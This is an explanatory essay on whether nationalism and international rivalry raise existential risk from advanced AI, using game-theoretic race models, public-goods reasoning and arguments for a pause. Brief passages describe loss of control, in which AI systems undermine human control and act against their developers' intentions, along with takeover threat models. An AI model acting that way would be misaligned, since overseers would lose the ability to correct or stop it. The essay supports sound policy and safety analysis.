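# Nationalism, International Cooperation and Existential Risk from Advanced AI

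## What is claimed about nationalism, cooperation and AI catastrophe

A few companies and states are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of work. Many researchers think such systems could cause a worldwide disaster if their developers are careless. One long-standing claim is that governments make such a disaster more likely when they turn inward, distrust foreigners and leave shared institutions, and less likely when they cooperate. The opposing view is that one careful nation with a large technological lead could protect the world better than an agreement among rivals could.

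An early version of the claim appeared in *The Problem with Brexit*, published on 1 July 2016, eight days after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Danny Bressler wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. He argued that retreat from international institutions would make it harder for humanity to deal with its greatest problems, and he named Donald Trump, Nigel Farage, Marine Le Pen and Heinz-Christian Strache as nationalists whose policies would increase rivalry and suspicion between countries. He drew his evidence from the Cold War, giving international institutions and agreements much of the credit for humanity's seventy years without a global nuclear war. He expected AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology to give their developers power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and argued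 that a new arms race would sooner or later lead to a catastrophe instead of another close call.

Bressler asserted this link without testing it. He asked how the Cold War would have gone without the United Nations and conceded that nobody can know, but still concluded that the chances of catastrophe "would surely be higher". A single history is not enough evidence for that conclusion, because nuclear deterrence or luck might also explain why those seventy years passed without catastrophe. He also treated a vote to leave a regional union, nationalist sentiment and an arms race between great powers as parts of one trend, although any of them can occur without the others. Political scientists have since tested one part of the argument by studying how nationalist governments treat their international commitments.

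In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik expected governments to take control of advanced AI at some point because of its military importance. He argued that hostility between them would encourage risk-taking, hostile aims and errors of judgement. His remedies included stronger international institutions, better treaties, better ways for each party to verify that the others are keeping their agreements, and less nationalism. On nationalism, he argued that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

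The claim now also appears in a milder form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, backed by experts in many countries, states that AI risks are "usually best addressed by coalitions". That could be true even if nationalism does not raise the danger, since a nationalist government might join a coalition that served its interests.

### The main terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and an existential risk is global and terminal. His *Existential Risk* (2013) defines such a risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential.

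The bar for an existential risk is much higher than the usual one for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of causing such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk.

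Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. (US officials now use "super intelligence" much more broadly, for AI in general.) The main route from superintelligence to existential catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under its account, the systems must be able to undermine human control and have a propensity to do so. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level that loss of control would require, and it found that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is. It came out in February, before the AI incidents of summer 2026 made the question more pressing.

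Nationalism is the view that one's own nation's standing and interests should come first. Political insularity is a government's or public's preference for acting alone, shown in distrust of foreigners, refusal of international commitments and withdrawal from shared institutions. The two often occur together, but a nationalist government may value an international institution that raises its country's standing, and a public may want to stay out of other countries' affairs without thinking its own nation superior.

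Neither is the same as rivalry. Switzerland stayed outside the United Nations until 2002 and threatened nobody. The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the Security Council throughout the Cold War and signed arms treaties, while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other. Bressler's own example is therefore a case of intense hostility inside working institutions. The difference matters for AI because an insular country with no advanced AI projects can do little to start a race, whereas two hostile powers can race even while taking part in international summits.

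### From domestic politics to catastrophe

The argument that nationalism raises existential risk depends on several steps, and a weakness in any of them would weaken the whole argument. Domestic politics changes relations between states. Those relations then affect how much effort developers put into safety and how fast they work, and both affect the probability that a very powerful system escapes control.

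In formal models of AI races, enmity measures how bad a rival's safe success is for a state, on a scale from 0 (as good as the state's own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Nationalism can raise enmity, because a government that puts national standing first has more reason to mind who wins. An insular government may also prefer its own project to a shared one, which adds to the number of separate projects. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. In this model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

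Politics also affects how much rivals know about each other, and knowing less may be safer. According to *Racing to the precipice*, more information about the other teams increases the risk. If that result also applies to states, secrecy between countries could remove one source of danger even as distrust adds another. Tomasik saw a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's argument that competing teams would fail to share insights about how to control AI. He replied that they would also fail to share insights about how to build it, which would slow everyone down, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

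Trust and institutions are the last items on the list of what politics can change, and scholars disagree about how much it can change them. Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral student in international relations, set out the main positions in *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (2020). Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states. They argue that each state must ensure its own survival, can never be sure of another's intentions, and worries about relative gains, meaning whether its partner gets more out of a deal than it does. Neoliberal institutionalists answer that states meet repeatedly, so they can punish cheating and link issues, for example by raising tariffs on a partner that breaks an arms agreement. Constructivists hold that ideas and identities shape how a state sees its interests, and that states may see each other as enemies, rivals or friends.

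These positions imply different views of nationalism's effects. If the realists are right, a change of government in Washington or Beijing makes little difference, because the structure of world politics would push any government towards competition. If the constructivists are right, nationalist rhetoric can turn a rival into an enemy and so create part of the hostility it describes. On the institutionalist view, nationalism does damage mainly by leading states to withdraw from international institutions, which removes the means of punishing states that break agreements.

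The second claimed path to catastrophe is war rather than loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan leads to fighting.

### Why one country's failure can harm all

The argument for cooperation rests on the premise that the results of nationalist politics in one country would also fall on people elsewhere. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with a stable climate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the safe development of advanced AI may be a public good on a global scale. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because each contributor bears the full burden of its contribution but receives only part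 of the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, separately from its survey results, similarly argues that an AI company that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the added safety benefits society at large.

How individual efforts combine also matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed a simple sum and that other rules are common. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the effort of each of n states and X for the protection that all of them receive:

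- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose four states make efforts of 9, 8, 8 and 2. The resulting level of the good is 27 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the most careful state raises its effort from 9 to 10, everyone gains under the sum and best-shot rules, but nobody gains under the weakest-link rule. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, treat the way efforts combine as one of four properties that influence whether states will supply a good and what sort of intervention it needs.

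Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because a disease can return from the last country that harbours it. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, since unsafe development in any one place could endanger people everywhere. For AI, the weakest link can only be a state or company able to build a dangerous system. Few can today, which is why so much of the debate concerns the United States and China, but the number grows as the technology spreads.

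AI does not fit the rule in every respect. Blomquist and colleagues class fundamental technical advances, such as better methods of proving that software behaves as intended, as best-shot goods, because one group can make the discovery and all can use it. But the least careful developer still has to adopt the method. A larger exception would arise if the first superintelligence were safe and strong enough to stop or repel every unsafe system that came later. Protection would then depend on the best effort in the world, and a careful leader could defend even countries that had done nothing. This would probably require a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and other states would have to rely on the leader's goodwill. The exception fails if an unsafe system comes first, or if attack with advanced AI is much easier than defence.

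Blomquist and colleagues allow for a less extreme case, in which a great power provides some safety on its own because it benefits enough to make this worthwhile without help from others. They warn that such uncoordinated action may still intensify a race and cancel part of the gain. States may also be reluctant to share safety work with competitors, because some of it makes AI more capable.

### Two games between rival states

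Under a pure weakest-link rule, a state gains nothing by exceeding the others' lowest effort and hurts itself by falling below it, so it wants to match them. But racing can also give a state an advantage over its rival. A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get there first. In two simple game-theory models of this choice, states A and B decide once, at the same time, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing only its own.

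The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same holds for B. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each state gets 1 when both could have had 3. More trust would not help, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. Enforcement could help, since a penalty of 2 for racing against a partner that keeps its word would cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint.

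That penalty would turn the dilemma into a trust game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A typical version has these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If A believes B will show restraint with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is therefore better only if p is greater than 2/3. If a nationalist turn in B's politics lowered A's estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, A would switch to racing, even if B still intended to show restraint.

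Enmity changes the payoffs instead. If A came to regard a victory by B as much worse, so that restraining alone was worth −2 to A rather than 0, A would do better by restraining only if p exceeded 0.8. Distrust and enmity can therefore each turn a trust game into a race, and together they do so more easily.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the rivalry over AI safety as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states limit their safety efforts because they fear competitors will spend the same resources on offensive capabilities or economic advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that the trust game fits better, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. They disagree about whether a state that races while its rival holds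 back can expect a better result than it would get from mutual restraint. The answer depends heavily on how likely the winner is to keep control of the AI it has built.

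## How rivalry lowers the safety of the winning AI

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game assume that racing is dangerous. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modelled where that danger could come from. In their model, each development team chooses how careful to be, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. The mathematics is the same if each team is a state.

### The rules of the race

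In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

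A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. Here e is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

μ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions. If μ is 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart, so cutting safety rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by cutting its safety by a tenth. As μ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

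The solution is the Nash equilibrium of this contest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### How careful each team is

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival raises its expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es, so the benefit of the cut is εes/μ. The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, because its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

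es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses total safety.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The most capable team still wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all the others are weaker. A strong team has more to lose from cutting safety, because it will probably win without doing so. Write s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting benefit equal to cost again gives

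es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(en − e + 1)

with the same maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a team with twice the capability takes twice the precautions.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities, and let s be the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays only if

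s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. At that level the laggard stops undercutting, because the gain from winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster. If the gap Δ is 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it expects from letting the leader win.

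### A worked example

The overall risk of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| n = 2, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| n = 5, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
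| n = 5, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, halving the enmity between them removes the danger entirely, because both then choose total safety. Halving it helps much less when each team knows its own capability.

These numbers describe the model and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured μ or e for a real AI race, and other values give very different results. For example, with five fully hostile teams and μ = 10, the three risks are 0, 0.01 and 0.22. The useful result is that, in all three cases, reducing enmity or giving skill a larger role never increases the risk.

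The race also leaves the racers themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), one of several works that build on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before the race begins. For two teams with e = 1, this is half the expected safety level. If both chose total safety, each would expect 0.5. In the equilibrium without information, each expects 0.25, yet as in the prisoner's dilemma, neither can gain by becoming more careful alone.

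### Where nationalism and joint projects enter

Nationalism raises e, the model's measure of enmity, because it gives a government more reason to care who wins. According to Armstrong and colleagues, nations could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims.

However, e can also be high for reasons that have little to do with national feeling. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high either because two states are already rivals or because losing would seriously damage a state's security. They expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. The loser of a race to superintelligence might be at the winner's mercy. A government with no nationalist leanings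 could therefore have a high e, and a change of government might reduce it only slightly.

Full enmity (e = 1) is still an extreme assumption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) criticises its own race model for assuming that defeat by a rival state is as bad as catastrophe, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. If so, e is below 1 even between hostile powers.

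Mergers and joint projects reduce the number of teams, n. With μ = 1, e = 1 and all capabilities known, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 0.83 to 0.67, about as much as halving the enmity among all five. A single merger, from five teams to four, lowers it only to 0.80. More teams can be safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.03 to 0.01.

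The model treats a merger only as a reduction in the number of teams, n, with capabilities drawn from the same range as before. A real merger would also pool talent and computing power. If the second and third teams merged, they might come closer to the leader, which would leave the leader less room for safety. A merger that includes the leader does not have this drawback.

Nationalism's effect on n is also less clear than its effect on e. An insular government may stay out of shared projects, but it might also merge its own companies into one national project. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give some reason to think that such a merger could help. They model firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote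 more of it to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation improves welfare only in some settings, though, and a national project that frightened a rival government could add more risk by raising e than it removed by lowering n.

### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy seems protective in the 2013 model. The risk is never higher when nobody knows any team's capability than when teams know their own or everyone's. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much skill matters. In the table, two teams with e = 0.5 face a risk of 0.42 when both capabilities are public and 0.56 when each team knows only its own. When skill matters more, with e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk for two teams is 0.23 when both capabilities are public and 0.08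 when each team knows only its own.

When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is also weak. The chance of this falls roughly as 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, the danger arises when the top two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption and obtained a different answer. In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In theirs, two states race and luck plays a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, state 1 wins with probability

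exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure chance. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the leader wins for certain, as in the original model.

Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has less reason to give up safety for a small lead when that lead may not matter. Some states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but others cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Unless small leads decide the race, the first effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) exceeds 6. Having no information, even about oneself, is at least as safe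 as having private information, but a state with a serious AI programme can hardly remain that ignorant.

The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was slightly behind in a close contest, and sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but were not chosen to test it. The missile case also matches the mechanism poorly, because the danger came mainly from the number of weapons and much less from careless engineering.

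Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, and this may change over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments believed that extra effort would be worthwhile. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would be most useful early in the race and could become dangerous near its end.

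In all these models, each team chooses its safety once and cannot respond to what others do. When rivals can respond, information can also help them sustain mutual restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. If new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a while before release, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

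Sharing the technology has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab bears the full danger that its research adds, so all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. Real labs are much less open than this, since they publish late and keep some work private.

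The case for secrecy between countries therefore applies only if small leads decide the race and rivals cannot respond to each other. Neither condition is likely to hold throughout a contest that lasts for years.

### The laggard that gambles

When all capabilities are public in the 2013 model, a wide gap is safe because the laggard gives up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a gap can also be the most dangerous situation. In their model, there are three levels of knowledge about a technology, and each of two states has a fixed chance in each period of moving up a level. Each state can wait or use the technology at once. A state at the middle level can use the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level the technology is safe. A disaster lowers both states'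 payoffs by 1, while defeat lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

A laggard at the bottom level has only crude technology that it barely understands. It waits unless enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of winning. In that case, it takes the risk of using the technology, because waiting would probably mean defeat. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance with a version it understood better, so the shared risk can fall when a very hostile laggard that is close behind catches up. When the laggard is weaker or less hostile, catching up raises the shared risk.

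Stafford and colleagues express part of this result using the product of the hostility between the states, e, and the performance of the crude technology, p. Let δ be the risk of disaster each time a state uses a version one level below its best. Under certain conditions, neither state uses the technology before it is safe if ep is at most 2δ. Above a higher threshold, the laggard gambles. Greater hostility can therefore lead the laggard to gamble on worse technology, and better technology can lead it to gamble when hostility is lower, but it still waits if either is very low.

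A third party could then lower the risk by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. This complicates the case for export controls, which may hold a rival back without taking it out of the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their model as general advice to widen or narrow the gap. They suggest building institutions to reduce enmity may work better, and in their model less enmity never increases the risk.

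They also find that safer technology can lead to bolder use, an effect known as risk compensation. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, an equilibrium exists in which both hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk, because it would lead both states to make attempts they could previously have avoided. Further improvements would reduce the total risk, because the states would already be using the technology at every stage.

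Risk compensation is less of a problem between very hostile states, since they may already be using the riskiest versions. For AI, this suggests that sharing a modest safety improvement with a rival can do harm, though a large improvement is much more likely to help.

There is little direct evidence that people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 online participants played companies in two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

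The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were about as likely to choose the unsafe option when its maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players copied each other. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, their odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it.

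The evidence that falling behind makes players take risks is weaker than the title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The experiment better supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness. The penalty also fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to the AI case.

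### How far the assumptions hold

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely heavily on any single race model, including their own. They note that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. They attribute this to AI progress being too uncertain for corner-cutting to be worthwhile. Alternatively, some of the model's other assumptions may be wrong.

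All the race models assume in some form that making AI safer slows its development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly. In its model, each economy values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and this rivalry pushes safety below the best level for the world if alignment work, which aims to make AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Some alignment work probably speeds it up, because customers want systems that follow instructions. Long testing and limits on a system's access to the outside world are harder to reconcile with speed. The physicist Edward Teller faced this choice between testing and speed during the Manhattan Project. He feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests.

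Rivalry can also lower safety when no lab cuts the share of computing power it devotes to safety. Gan fixes that share at 5% and lets labs choose only how fast to develop capabilities. Knowledge about safety builds up month by month, so labs that race faster know less about safety when they reach dangerous capabilities. In an illustrative example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research effort, the same labs would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety while the race continues would lower the chance only from 75% to 53.6%.

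The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. But Gan's distinction matters for policy, because a rule that protects safety budgets might do little to stop labs from racing on speed. One careful lab also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is more doubtful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that it could fail if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spying, independent discovery or the spread of the technology prevents anyone from keeping a monopoly. Coming second would then be less harmful, which amounts to a lower e. A promise by the winner to share its gains would have a similar effect if the losers believed it. However, if many states soon obtained the technology, more states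 could misuse it or lose control of it.

If the winner takes almost the entire prize, greater danger does not necessarily restrain anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early even when they expect this to leave them worse off, and a more severe catastrophe makes this more common. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that high risk rules out permanent racing. The model by Roussel and colleagues, which lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, is one of several in which catastrophe can be so much worse than defeat that self-interest favours a pause.

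States are also not single agents. The United States and China each have several competing AI companies, whose managers care about profits and reputation as well as the nation's position. A company's e depends largely on what it would lose to a competitor, which may be in the same city. Stronger nationalism raises e only if it changes what companies want or if the government can direct them. A less nationalist government would not end the race between domestic companies. Gan finds that each additional lab strengthens every lab's incentive to race, an effect that requires no hostility between countries.

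Political systems may matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies mind more, as they tend to be more careful about casualties in war. In the model, a democracy racing against an autocracy lowers its own safety level in response to its rival's corner-cutting. Whether democracies are more careful with risky technologies is an open question, and the Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt it.

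The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety level. This is reasonable if disaster can happen only when someone switches on the first superintelligence, but losing projects may run dangerous tests before then. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as γs₁ + (1 − γ)s₂, where s₁ is the winner's safety, s₂ is the loser's, and γ lies between 0.5 and 1. Lower values of γ make the race more dangerous, because safety becomes more of a public good and each state supplies less of it. Weak states sometimes become more careful, because their choices affect overall safety even if they lose, but not by enough to offset the added danger.

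When both states' safety counts about equally, or when small leads decide the race, risk rises steeply as enmity first increases, then levels off near its maximum. Two hostile governments in such a race could therefore become considerably friendlier without making it much safer.

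## When a pause serves each state's own interest

In the race models in the previous section, states race and choose how careful to be. Each state might instead choose a pause, meaning a halt to developing more capable AI. Whether a pause would serve its interests depends on which game it faces, a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

### The case for racing

Many supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous, but argue that no state can remove the danger by stopping alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the case for racing, but quotes another advocate who argues that the loser could not build its own system in time to retaliate, and that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

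If they are right, a state that pauses alone gives up the prize and gains little safety, because its rival carries on. If the rival pauses, racing is even more attractive, because victory is then very likely. Racing is therefore the best choice in both cases, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, applied this reasoning to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence soon after the call, backed by more than $53 billion. It concluded that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

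The argument for racing is strong when the rival is certain to race, but weaker when the rival would pause, because racing alone creates a danger that would otherwise not exist. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this choice for AI that improves itself, and finds that it can be a prisoner's dilemma if the risks from separate projects add up and a trust game if they do not.

Suppose, for example, that a project brings its own state a benefit of 1 and imposes an expected loss of r on both states. If a second project adds another loss of r, each state gains 1 − r by racing, whatever its rival does. It races if r is below 1 and pauses if r is above 1, so trust makes no difference. Now suppose that the first project creates all the danger and a second adds none. If r is 1.5 and the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too, because racing would bring it a net loss of 0.5. If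 the rival races, the state loses 1.5 by pausing and only 0.5 by racing. Each state does best by matching its rival, which makes this a trust game. Here, a trust game arises only if the expected loss exceeds the benefit and the rival's project would already create most of the danger.

### Why the prize may not be worth winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of those who want to race. They assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous for the winner too.

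Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence and its military power grew very quickly. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene. But a system that could overwhelm every other military could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control. Rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, because methods that controlled weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Racing would also pressure states to move resources from control research to capabilities.

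Even if a state kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They also expect a race to increase the risk of war between great powers. If these dangers are serious enough, each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than win the race.

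The argument is more convincing about how bad a loss of control would be than about how likely it is. An advocate of racing can accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal and still put the chance of losing control at 1%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability, and show only that assuming a decisive advantage should raise one's estimate of it.

They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they think the United States could continue. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because the same companies use the same data centres to sell ordinary AI services and to develop more capable systems. A state seeking a more modest economic advantage could therefore end up in the dangerous race to superintelligence.

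### How much confidence a pause requires

Even if both states prefer a joint pause, neither wants to pause alone. In the trust game introduced earlier, a state gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. It should therefore pause only if it is more than 2/3 confident that its rival will too.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any trust game. Let p be the probability that the rival will pause. Let h be what a state loses by pausing, rather than racing, when its rival races. Let k be what it gains by pausing, rather than racing, when its rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice if

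p > h/(h + k)

In the earlier game, h is 2 − 0 = 2 and k is 4 − 3 = 1, which gives 2/3. In a prisoner's dilemma, k is negative, so pausing is not in a state's own interest even if it is certain that its rival will pause.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs to each state of 10 if both pause, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. (Their table matches their description only if the second state's payoff comes first.) With these numbers h is 1 and k is 8, so a state should pause if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same, though a trust game with other payoffs can require much more confidence.

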